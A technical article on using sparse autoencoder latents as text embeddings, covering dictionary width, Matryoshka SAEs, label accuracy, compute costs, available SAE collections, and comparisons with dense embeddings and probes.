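The correlation test shows most clearly that a narrow dictionary can miss specific concepts. Jiang and colleagues hid ten invented texts among 990 documents from the Pile. These were Croatian texts full of emojis, explanations of baseball rules in slang, and conservative views on economics in an academic style. The researchers then searched for pairs of latents that fire together unusually often although their labels have little to do with each other. With the narrow dictionary, they found none of the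 planted pairs, probably in part because none of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic". Clustering texts by language with this SAE would probably not separate Croatian from neighbouring languages, however many clusters the analyst asked for.

Clustering the news paragraphs did not require such specific latents, because their topics and other properties were all broad. A dictionary of 16,000 latents has room for such common concepts, which is probably why it could separate the paragraphs along the different properties too.

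For retrieval, Jiang and colleagues also tested a width of about 32,000 on the smaller model, and widths of about 16,000 and 131,000 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. Retrieval improved with both reader model size and dictionary width, but width had the larger effect. At a width of about 16,000, the two models performed about equally well, although the larger has about 9.2 billion parameters and the smaller about 2.6 billion.

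A wider dictionary is a safer choice for retrieval than for clustering. The retrieval score is a weighted sum over several latents, so when a property is split across three latents, a text can still score highly if any one of them fires strongly. Clustering uses Jaccard similarity, which is lower when two texts activate different latents, even if those latents represent parts of the same property. The retrieval gains are therefore weak evidence that a wider dictionary would give better clusters, and the clustering test showed no clear need for one.

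These SAEs probably differed in more than width. Gemma Scope contains several SAEs of the same width with different numbers of active latents, and Jiang and colleagues identify theirs by width alone. Width also doesn't explain why the Llama SAE found known differences much better than the larger Gemma dictionary in the table, since both have the same number of latents. The Llama SAE uses a far larger, instruction-tuned model and has different labels.

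### Four settings that are easy to confuse

An analyst can get finer or coarser results by changing any of four numbers, and they do different things.

| Setting | Who chooses it | Examples | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | The developer of the SAE | 16,384 or 65,536 | Which properties can have a latent, and how finely they split |
| Active latents per token | The developer of the SAE | 121 on average in Goodfire's SAE | How readily latents fire |
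| Latents kept | The analyst, for each question | 100 per key phrase, or 500 in all | Which properties count towards similarity |
| Number of clusters | The analyst, for each run | 3, 5 or 50 | How many groups the program returns |

The effects of width and the number of active latents are easy to confuse because raising either makes latents more specific. When O'Neill and colleagues matched latents across their SAEs, raising either one reduced the similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE. But the number of active latents also affects which mistakes latents make. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, latents from SAEs with few active latents rarely fired wrongly but missed many cases, while latents from SAEs with many active latents caught more cases but fired wrongly more often. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with about 25 to 50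 active latents per token in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half.

The number of latents to keep should depend on the dictionary's width. If a property has 60 latents in a narrow dictionary and 180 in a wide one, keeping 100 adds 40 irrelevant latents in the narrow dictionary and misses 80 relevant ones in the wide one. If two widths are compared with the same number of latents, coverage of the property therefore differs along with the width.

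Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether the dictionary has 16,000 latents or 131,000. The dictionary's width affects where the borders between those groups can fall. In the apology example, clustering with the narrow dictionary cannot separate refusals from admissions of error.

### Coarse and fine latents together

A developer can also train the SAE to keep its general latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The new latents are each easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for punctuation in general, even though the language model may use that concept.

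A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at a set $M$ of nested widths:

$$L(x)=\sum_{m\in M}\|x-\hat{x}^{(m)}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(m)}$ is the vector rebuilt from only the first $m$ latents, with the usual limit on active latents. The first latents must reconstruct the vector reasonably well without the later ones, so they cover general properties, and the later latents can add detail.

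This penalizes absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains the apologetic latent but not the refusal latent, and the input is a refusal with activation vector $p+c$. If the apologetic latent fires, the inner dictionary can recover $p$ and misses only $c$, for an error of 1. If absorption keeps the latent from firing, the inner dictionary misses both parts and the error is 2.

In nested training, an apologetic latent in a small inner dictionary can further reduce reconstruction error by tilting its direction slightly from $p$ towards $c$, since the two often occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this merging hedging, and finds that the reconstruction term causes it and that it is stronger in narrower dictionaries. The inner latents may therefore be general but still mix features.

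*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some evidence that nested training organises latents by level. For each latent, it averages the dictionary positions of the five most similar latents. In a Matryoshka SAE with nested widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, this average jumps at exactly those boundaries. An analyst could therefore cluster on the first 16,384 latents for broad groups and on all of them for finer ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test a Matryoshka SAE, so the effect on clusters remains to be measured.

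An analyst with an ordinary SAE can instead merge latents after training, putting the error, refusal and service-phrase latents into one group that counts as present if any of them fires. The similarity between the shop and the chatbot then returns to 1. In the emotion example, merging the latents into one group for sadness and one for surprise makes text X equally similar to Y and Z. Merging also makes up for activations lost to absorption, because the group still counts as present when only the refusal latent fires.

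It is hard to choose which latents to group together. Labels can help, but they are sometimes wrong or too broad. Bricken and colleagues found that latents for similar concepts have similar decoder directions, so latents can also be grouped without labels. O'Neill and colleagues build feature families from latents that fire together, but this can miss latents that have split into alternatives, such as those for small and capital "L", because they seldom fire on the same token. Splitting also does not follow a tree, so one latent may belong in two groups.

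*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes splitting a latent only if the split lets the SAE describe the data in fewer bits. If two properties, A and B, sometimes occur together, an SAE can give each its own latent, or it can use three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The version with three latents always has fewer active latents per text, so the pressure for sparsity favours it whether or not it takes fewer bits.

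In a simple form of the test, a latent that fires on a share $f$ of texts costs

$$H(f)=-f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits per text. Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of texts.

| Texts with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated properties) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5% (often together) | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

A third latent for the combination is useful if the two properties often occur together, but not if they are unrelated. For example, a latent for apologetic refusals is useful in a collection of chatbot answers, where apologies and refusals often go together, but unnecessary in a collection where they coincide only by chance.

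### Is there a right width?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests whether the number of features keeps growing as the dictionary does. It trains networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small logical tasks, so that the number of meaningful features has a known bound, and then trains SAEs with between half and 16 times as many latents as neurons. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features levels off as the dictionary grows. With a penalty of 0.01, it keeps growing at every width tested, because the SAE breaks single features into spurious pieces. At a penalty of 10, the features disappear.

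The result suggests that extra width need not cause endless splitting. However, it comes from a tiny network with known tasks, and the paper notes that absolute counts depend on the SAE. A strong penalty also makes the SAE sparser, and sparser SAEs have more absorption, which the feature count does not measure.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that a smaller dictionary finds broader versions of them that cover roughly the same concepts. If so, the features of a narrow dictionary are coarser versions of those in a wide one, and the exact width matters less. An analyst could start with the coarse groups and use a wider dictionary where the details matter.

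Later results only partly fit this picture. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2025 finding that when the width of an SAE doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest cover concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. Doubling from 16,384 latents would therefore give about 10,900 latents for new concepts and 21,800 for concepts similar to those already covered. An analyst who widens the dictionary to get finer detail will also get new concepts, and vice versa. The paper also cites evidence that many latents are combinations of more basic ones.

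The training loss does not determine the right width either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes data on which a dictionary of 1,000 random latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, so a lower loss is poor evidence that the extra latents correspond to anything in the texts. The right width for clustering, like the right number of clusters, depends on the question being asked.

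At the other extreme, an SAE with a very small dictionary can do the clustering itself. Suppose an SAE has 15 latents, can activate only one at a time, and receives one activation vector for each sentence of a reasoning trace. Each sentence then falls under exactly one latent, so the dictionary width is the number of categories. Some latents might represent restating the problem, others calculating, checking a result, or giving up on an approach. The method resembles K-means, except that it compares the directions of vectors, so strong and weak examples of the same step fall into the same category.

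In such an SAE, width is the only one of the four settings left to choose, because each sentence has one active latent, the analyst keeps all the latents, and each latent is a cluster. She loses the control that targeted clustering offers. The categories follow whatever varies most in the activation vectors, which could be the subject of the problem instead of the type of step, and 15 latents are too few to filter. A sentence that contains both a calculation and a check gets only one category. Steps that usually occur together may also share a latent, because hedging is most severe at small widths. To get finer categories, the analyst has to train a new SAE, whereas with a wide dictionary she can choose different latents or ask for more clusters.

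## What the sparse vectors capture that dense embeddings miss, and how far to trust them

Dictionary width limits which properties an SAE embedding can record. A dense embedding may hold some of the same properties, but spread across many dimensions, so they can't be read off directly. Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap by trying to predict each latent from the dense embedding of the same text.

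### Predicting latents from a dense embedding

They ran the reader model over 10,000 chatbot responses and noted which latents fired at least once in each. For each latent, they trained a classifier on the dense embeddings of 80% of the responses to predict whether the latent fired, then tested it on the other 20%. They left out latents that fired on fewer than ten of the 2,000 test responses, so the test doesn't cover properties that appear in fewer than about one response in 200.

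As in retrieval, average precision (AP) is higher for common latents even when the ranking is random, so the score corrects for the latent's frequency $f$:

$$NAP=\frac{AP-f}{1-f}$$

A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If a latent fires on 5% of responses and the classifier reaches an average precision of 0.43, the score is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues also compared each latent only with others of similar frequency, since a common latent gives the classifier more examples to learn from.

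In every frequency band, some latents were easier to predict than others. The table shortens the labels of some latents from the two extremes.

| Share of responses | Among the easiest to predict | Among the hardest to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% to 2.2% | Musical artists and their works; energy sources | Colours in programming or styling; attempting something difficult |
| 6.2% to 8.8% | Religious ceremonies; silver, copper or bronze | "The" before a general concept; command-line arguments |
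| 12.5% to 17.7% | The chemical industry; drugs and medications | An AI model's knowledge cutoff date; web addresses |

Most of the easy latents describe the subject of a response, while many of the hard ones describe a detail that can appear in a response on any subject. This fits the researchers' expectation that dense embeddings lose very generic and very specific properties, while max-pooling keeps them. Exceptions include German punctuation, which was among the easiest, probably because dense embeddings reflect a text's language, and mathematical equations, which were among the hardest although they sound like a subject.

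A low score can have causes other than missing information. In the lowest band in the table, the classifier had only about 130 to 180 positive examples, which may be too few to learn from. This is less likely to explain the score for web addresses, where it had at least 1,000. A latent may also be hard to predict because it fires erratically. To check this, Jiang and colleagues relabelled 20 latents from the most predictable tenth and 20 from the least predictable tenth, then tested whether a language model could use the labels to predict where the latents fire. The two groups did not differ significantly, so the hard-to-predict latents do not seem to be just noise, though 40 latents is a small sample. Absorption could also make a latent skip some texts that its label fits.

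A high score also does not mean that a dense search would find the property, because cosine search makes little use of information that a trained classifier can extract. The researchers did not run the test in reverse, so it does not measure what dense embeddings capture that the latents miss.

### Do latents fire where their labels apply?

An analyst who filters by label needs the latent for empathy to fire on empathetic texts and stay off elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read each text and decide whether the label's property was present. They treated its answers as correct and scored the latent with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of texts activating the latent that have the property) with recall $R$ (the share of texts with the property that activate the latent):

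$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a latent fires on 200 of 1,000 texts, the judge finds the property in 150, and 120 texts are in both groups. The latent's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.69.

The researchers used 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. They read the texts with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, using Goodfire SAEs that, as far as they know, share an architecture, width and training data. In each case they sampled 100 latents that fire on more than 10% of the texts.

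In the first version of the test, a language model relabelled each latent using texts from the collection being tested. On the Pile and the biology abstracts, F1 was about the same for both reader models. On GPT-5's answers, which resemble the SAEs' training conversations, the 70B model's median F1 was significantly higher.

The second version kept Goodfire's original labels, which were written from chat data. The 70B model's F1 scores were distributed similarly on all three collections. The 8B model's scores were also fairly stable, but varied more from latent to latent. Labels written from chat therefore seem to carry over to scientific abstracts. This reduces the concern that the SAE's training data makes it unsuitable for other text, but it does not show that the dictionary has a latent for every property a biologist would want.

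Jiang and colleagues conclude that raising F1 further depends more on changing the SAEs than on using a larger reader model. An analyst of scientific text could use the 8B model with about a ninth of the memory and lose little label accuracy.

This test covered only common latents, which have a higher chance F1. If a latent fires on half of all texts and its label fits half of them, chance alone gives an F1 of 0.5. If both rates are 10%, chance gives 0.1. The test also left out the rarer latents that a search for rare failures depends on. The judge can make mistakes too, and the test counted every activation above zero as a positive, however faint, so a threshold might improve precision.

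The SAE's design may matter too. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that narrower, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model are better for steering its output, whereas classification probably benefits from wider SAEs at early or late layers. Goodfire evaluated its SAEs on steering, among other tests, so they may not be the best ones available for classifying text.

### The price of reading every text

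Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE embeddings take more computation than dense ones. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 GB of memory. The SAE reads layer 50 of the model's 80, so anyone running the model on their own machines can stop there and save more than a third of the computation.

The comparison with language-model pipelines is more favourable, but the size of the saving depends on reusing the vectors. The SAE pipeline's roughly eightfold saving in tokens came from comparing several chatbots with one set of stored vectors. In a single comparison of two models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, it used 0.7 million tokens, against 1.3 million and 1.7 million for the two pipelines without an SAE. The saving in money may differ, because the price of a token depends on the model and on whether the model reads or writes it.

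Storing only the active latents keeps sparse vectors small. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, each latent's index fits in two bytes and its activation takes four more. A text with 900 active latents therefore takes 5.4 KB, less than half the size of a dense vector with 3,072 numbers at full precision.

The 2,048-token limit in these experiments came from Goodfire's online interface, and Llama itself can read much longer texts. An analyst facing a similar limit can split a report into pieces and take each latent's maximum activation across them. This matches max-pooling the whole report, except that each piece lacks the context before it, so a latent for a contradiction between page 2 and page 30 could not fire if those pages were in different pieces.

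### Which SAEs an analyst can still use

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the interface. An analyst with enough hardware can still compute the vectors, because Goodfire had published the weights of both SAEs a year earlier (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The labels are a bigger problem, because Goodfire directed users of the weights to the interface's software kit to get them.

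Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* added support for the 70B SAE through a software package and an online interface, but Neuronpedia's labels are uneven. It shows no explanation for latent 978, and its machine-written label for latent 45033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which no property filter could use. Writing new labels may be better. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, labelling 65,536 latents would cost about $13.

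Other latents are missing because Goodfire removed them, about 3.5% of the total in the 70B SAE, counting both harmful latents and dead ones that never fire. That is about 2,300 latents, which explains only a little over half of the 4,015 that lacked labels when Jiang and colleagues counted them. Goodfire removed about 30% of the 8B SAE's latents. Anyone searching for graphic criminal content should expect gaps in both SAEs.

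Several newer open collections could serve instead. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025; McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and 50 or 100 active per token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares the open collections.

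| Collection | Reader models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | Chatbot conversations |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public mixture of text |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, up to 27B | Proprietary |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | Proprietary |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu, educational web text |

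The SAE in *Qwen-Scope* closest to Goodfire's larger one has about 80,000 latents and is for Qwen3.5-27B, the collection's only instruction-tuned model. Layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers corresponds to about layer 40 of Qwen3.5-27B's 64. The collection also includes models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the compute needed to read a large archive. Jiang and colleagues tested none of these newer SAEs. Their results were weaker when they switched from Llama to the older Gemma 2 models, so an analyst who changes reader models should repeat at least the news-paragraph test.

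### Other ways to choose the property

Instruction-tuned embeddings are the simplest alternative. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained Instructor on hundreds of tasks, each with a written instruction, so that the same sentence can get a different vector for a different purpose. For clustering, the instruction is added to every text, so grouping by a new property requires embedding the whole collection again. The instruction also had little effect on the groups in the mathematics test.

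In the retrieval test, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a later model that also follows instructions, did not outperform ordinary embeddings combined with example phrases, although Jiang and colleagues report that it led the MTEB benchmark at the time. It still makes sense to try instructions first when the property is close to subject matter, because a dense model takes little compute to run and its dimensions don't need labels.

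Asking a language model questions gives more exact control over what each entry in a vector means. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) build vectors from a model's answers to yes/no questions about a text, and use them to predict brain responses to language. One entry might hold the answer to "Does the writer apologise?" Each entry's meaning comes from its question, so there is no separate label to get wrong, and a property doesn't split into latents the analyst didn't ask for. The model can still answer incorrectly, and someone has to think of the questions.

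The amount of computation grows with the number of questions. A hundred questions about 10,000 texts require a million answers, although one prompt can contain many questions. This method suits a fixed list of properties that an organisation will use repeatedly, such as ten kinds of customer complaint. An analyst who expects to look for different properties later is better served by an SAE embedding, because one pass over the texts records tens of thousands of properties.

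Labelling every text with a language model is usually better than using SAE embeddings when the collection is modest and the search is for a single well-defined property. Jiang and colleagues used this method to produce the relevance judgements for their retrieval benchmark, so the SAE's scores there measure how closely it matches a language model's judgements. An SAE embedding could still narrow down a large collection before a language model reads the remaining texts.

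Language models can also look for properties that nobody has specified. One test compared GPT-5 with the SAE at naming a known difference between two sets of texts. GPT-5 also rated how close each answer was to the truth, with 1 for the same meaning. GPT-5 did better when the difference was one of subject, averaging 0.90 on film genres against the SAE's 0.75. The two were about equal on tone, with GPT-5 averaging 0.78 and the SAE 0.80 on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones.

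The SAE had a clearer advantage in finding planted correlations, such as Croatian texts full of emojis. It recovered them when Llama was the reader model. Jiang and colleagues also gave the same 1,000 documents to a language model, reshuffling them ten times, and it found the correlations inconsistently even at temperature zero. The SAE method counts how often two latents fire together, so document order doesn't affect its results.

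### The case against SAEs from probing

None of these comparisons covers an analyst who already has labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. Neel Nanda co-authored both this paper and the one on SAE embeddings.

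They ran Gemma 2 9B over each text, took the activation vector of the last token and passed it through an SAE. Writing $z_i$ for the activation of latent $i$, they ranked latents by the gap between the average activation on positive and negative examples:

$$\Delta_i=\left|\,\overline{z_i}^{\,\text{positive}}-\overline{z_i}^{\,\text{negative}}\right|$$

A logistic regression was then trained on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activation vectors, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network. The metric was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

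Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick one method per task, and measured the test score of that choice with and without SAE probes among the options. They did this because comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test results would favour whichever side had more attempts. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. An SAE probe sometimes looked best on the validation data and then did worse on new examples.

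SAE probes gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unbalanced classes, or with up to half of the training labels flipped, although readable latents were expected to help more when data were scarce or unreliable. The probes also often did worse than logistic regression on texts that differed from the training set, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Dictionary width made little difference, but SAEs with more active latents did better.

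The labels were somewhat useful. For detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, the eight chosen latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the latents by how relevant their labels were, and keeping only the top one raised AUC on the changed texts by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. A third task, about whether a historical figure was a politician, seemed to need all eight latents. Filtering by label, which targeted clustering also relies on, can therefore remove useful information as well as accidental associations.

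Using only the last token may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because max-pooling can pick up a property from anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooled SAE probes, which looked promising at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that the SAE's apparent lead shrank once the dense probes could also weigh all the tokens, through attention pooling. The survey adds that studies with better results for SAEs need not contradict these findings, because they used different latents, classifiers and baselines.

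Work from 2026 mostly supports the negative result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activation vectors with known features, so bad labels can't explain a low score. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 for logistic regression trained directly on the vectors. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type of SAE that clearly beats older ones on the SAEBench benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

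These results do not settle whether sparse vectors help with clustering and property-based retrieval, which start without labelled examples. A probe learns from labels which directions in the activation vector to use, whereas cosine similarity between unlabelled activation vectors uses them all. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* notes that directions common to all inputs dominate these vectors, and that an SAE turns those directions into a few latents that fire on almost every input. An analyst can then down-weight or remove those latents without labelled texts.

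Sparse latents can help find patterns when nobody knows what to label. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune the language model Tülu 3, looking for latents in the prompts that occur together with latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in prompts occurred together with a latent for hope in responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even for some coding problems with several parts and a named or unnamed character. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same base model, never used it. A probe for the phrase would have been easy to train, but only after someone had noticed the phrase.

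The argument for staying with latents weakens once a search has found a few genuine cases. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear, attention and SAE probes. If the claim in its title holds up, an analyst could confirm ten results from a latent search and train a probe on them. The reader model has already computed the activations the probe needs, though the analyst has to save them along with the latents. A language model could also write the first positive examples, which would remove the need for an SAE at the start, but Jiang and colleagues used generated phrases only as search queries, not to train a probe.
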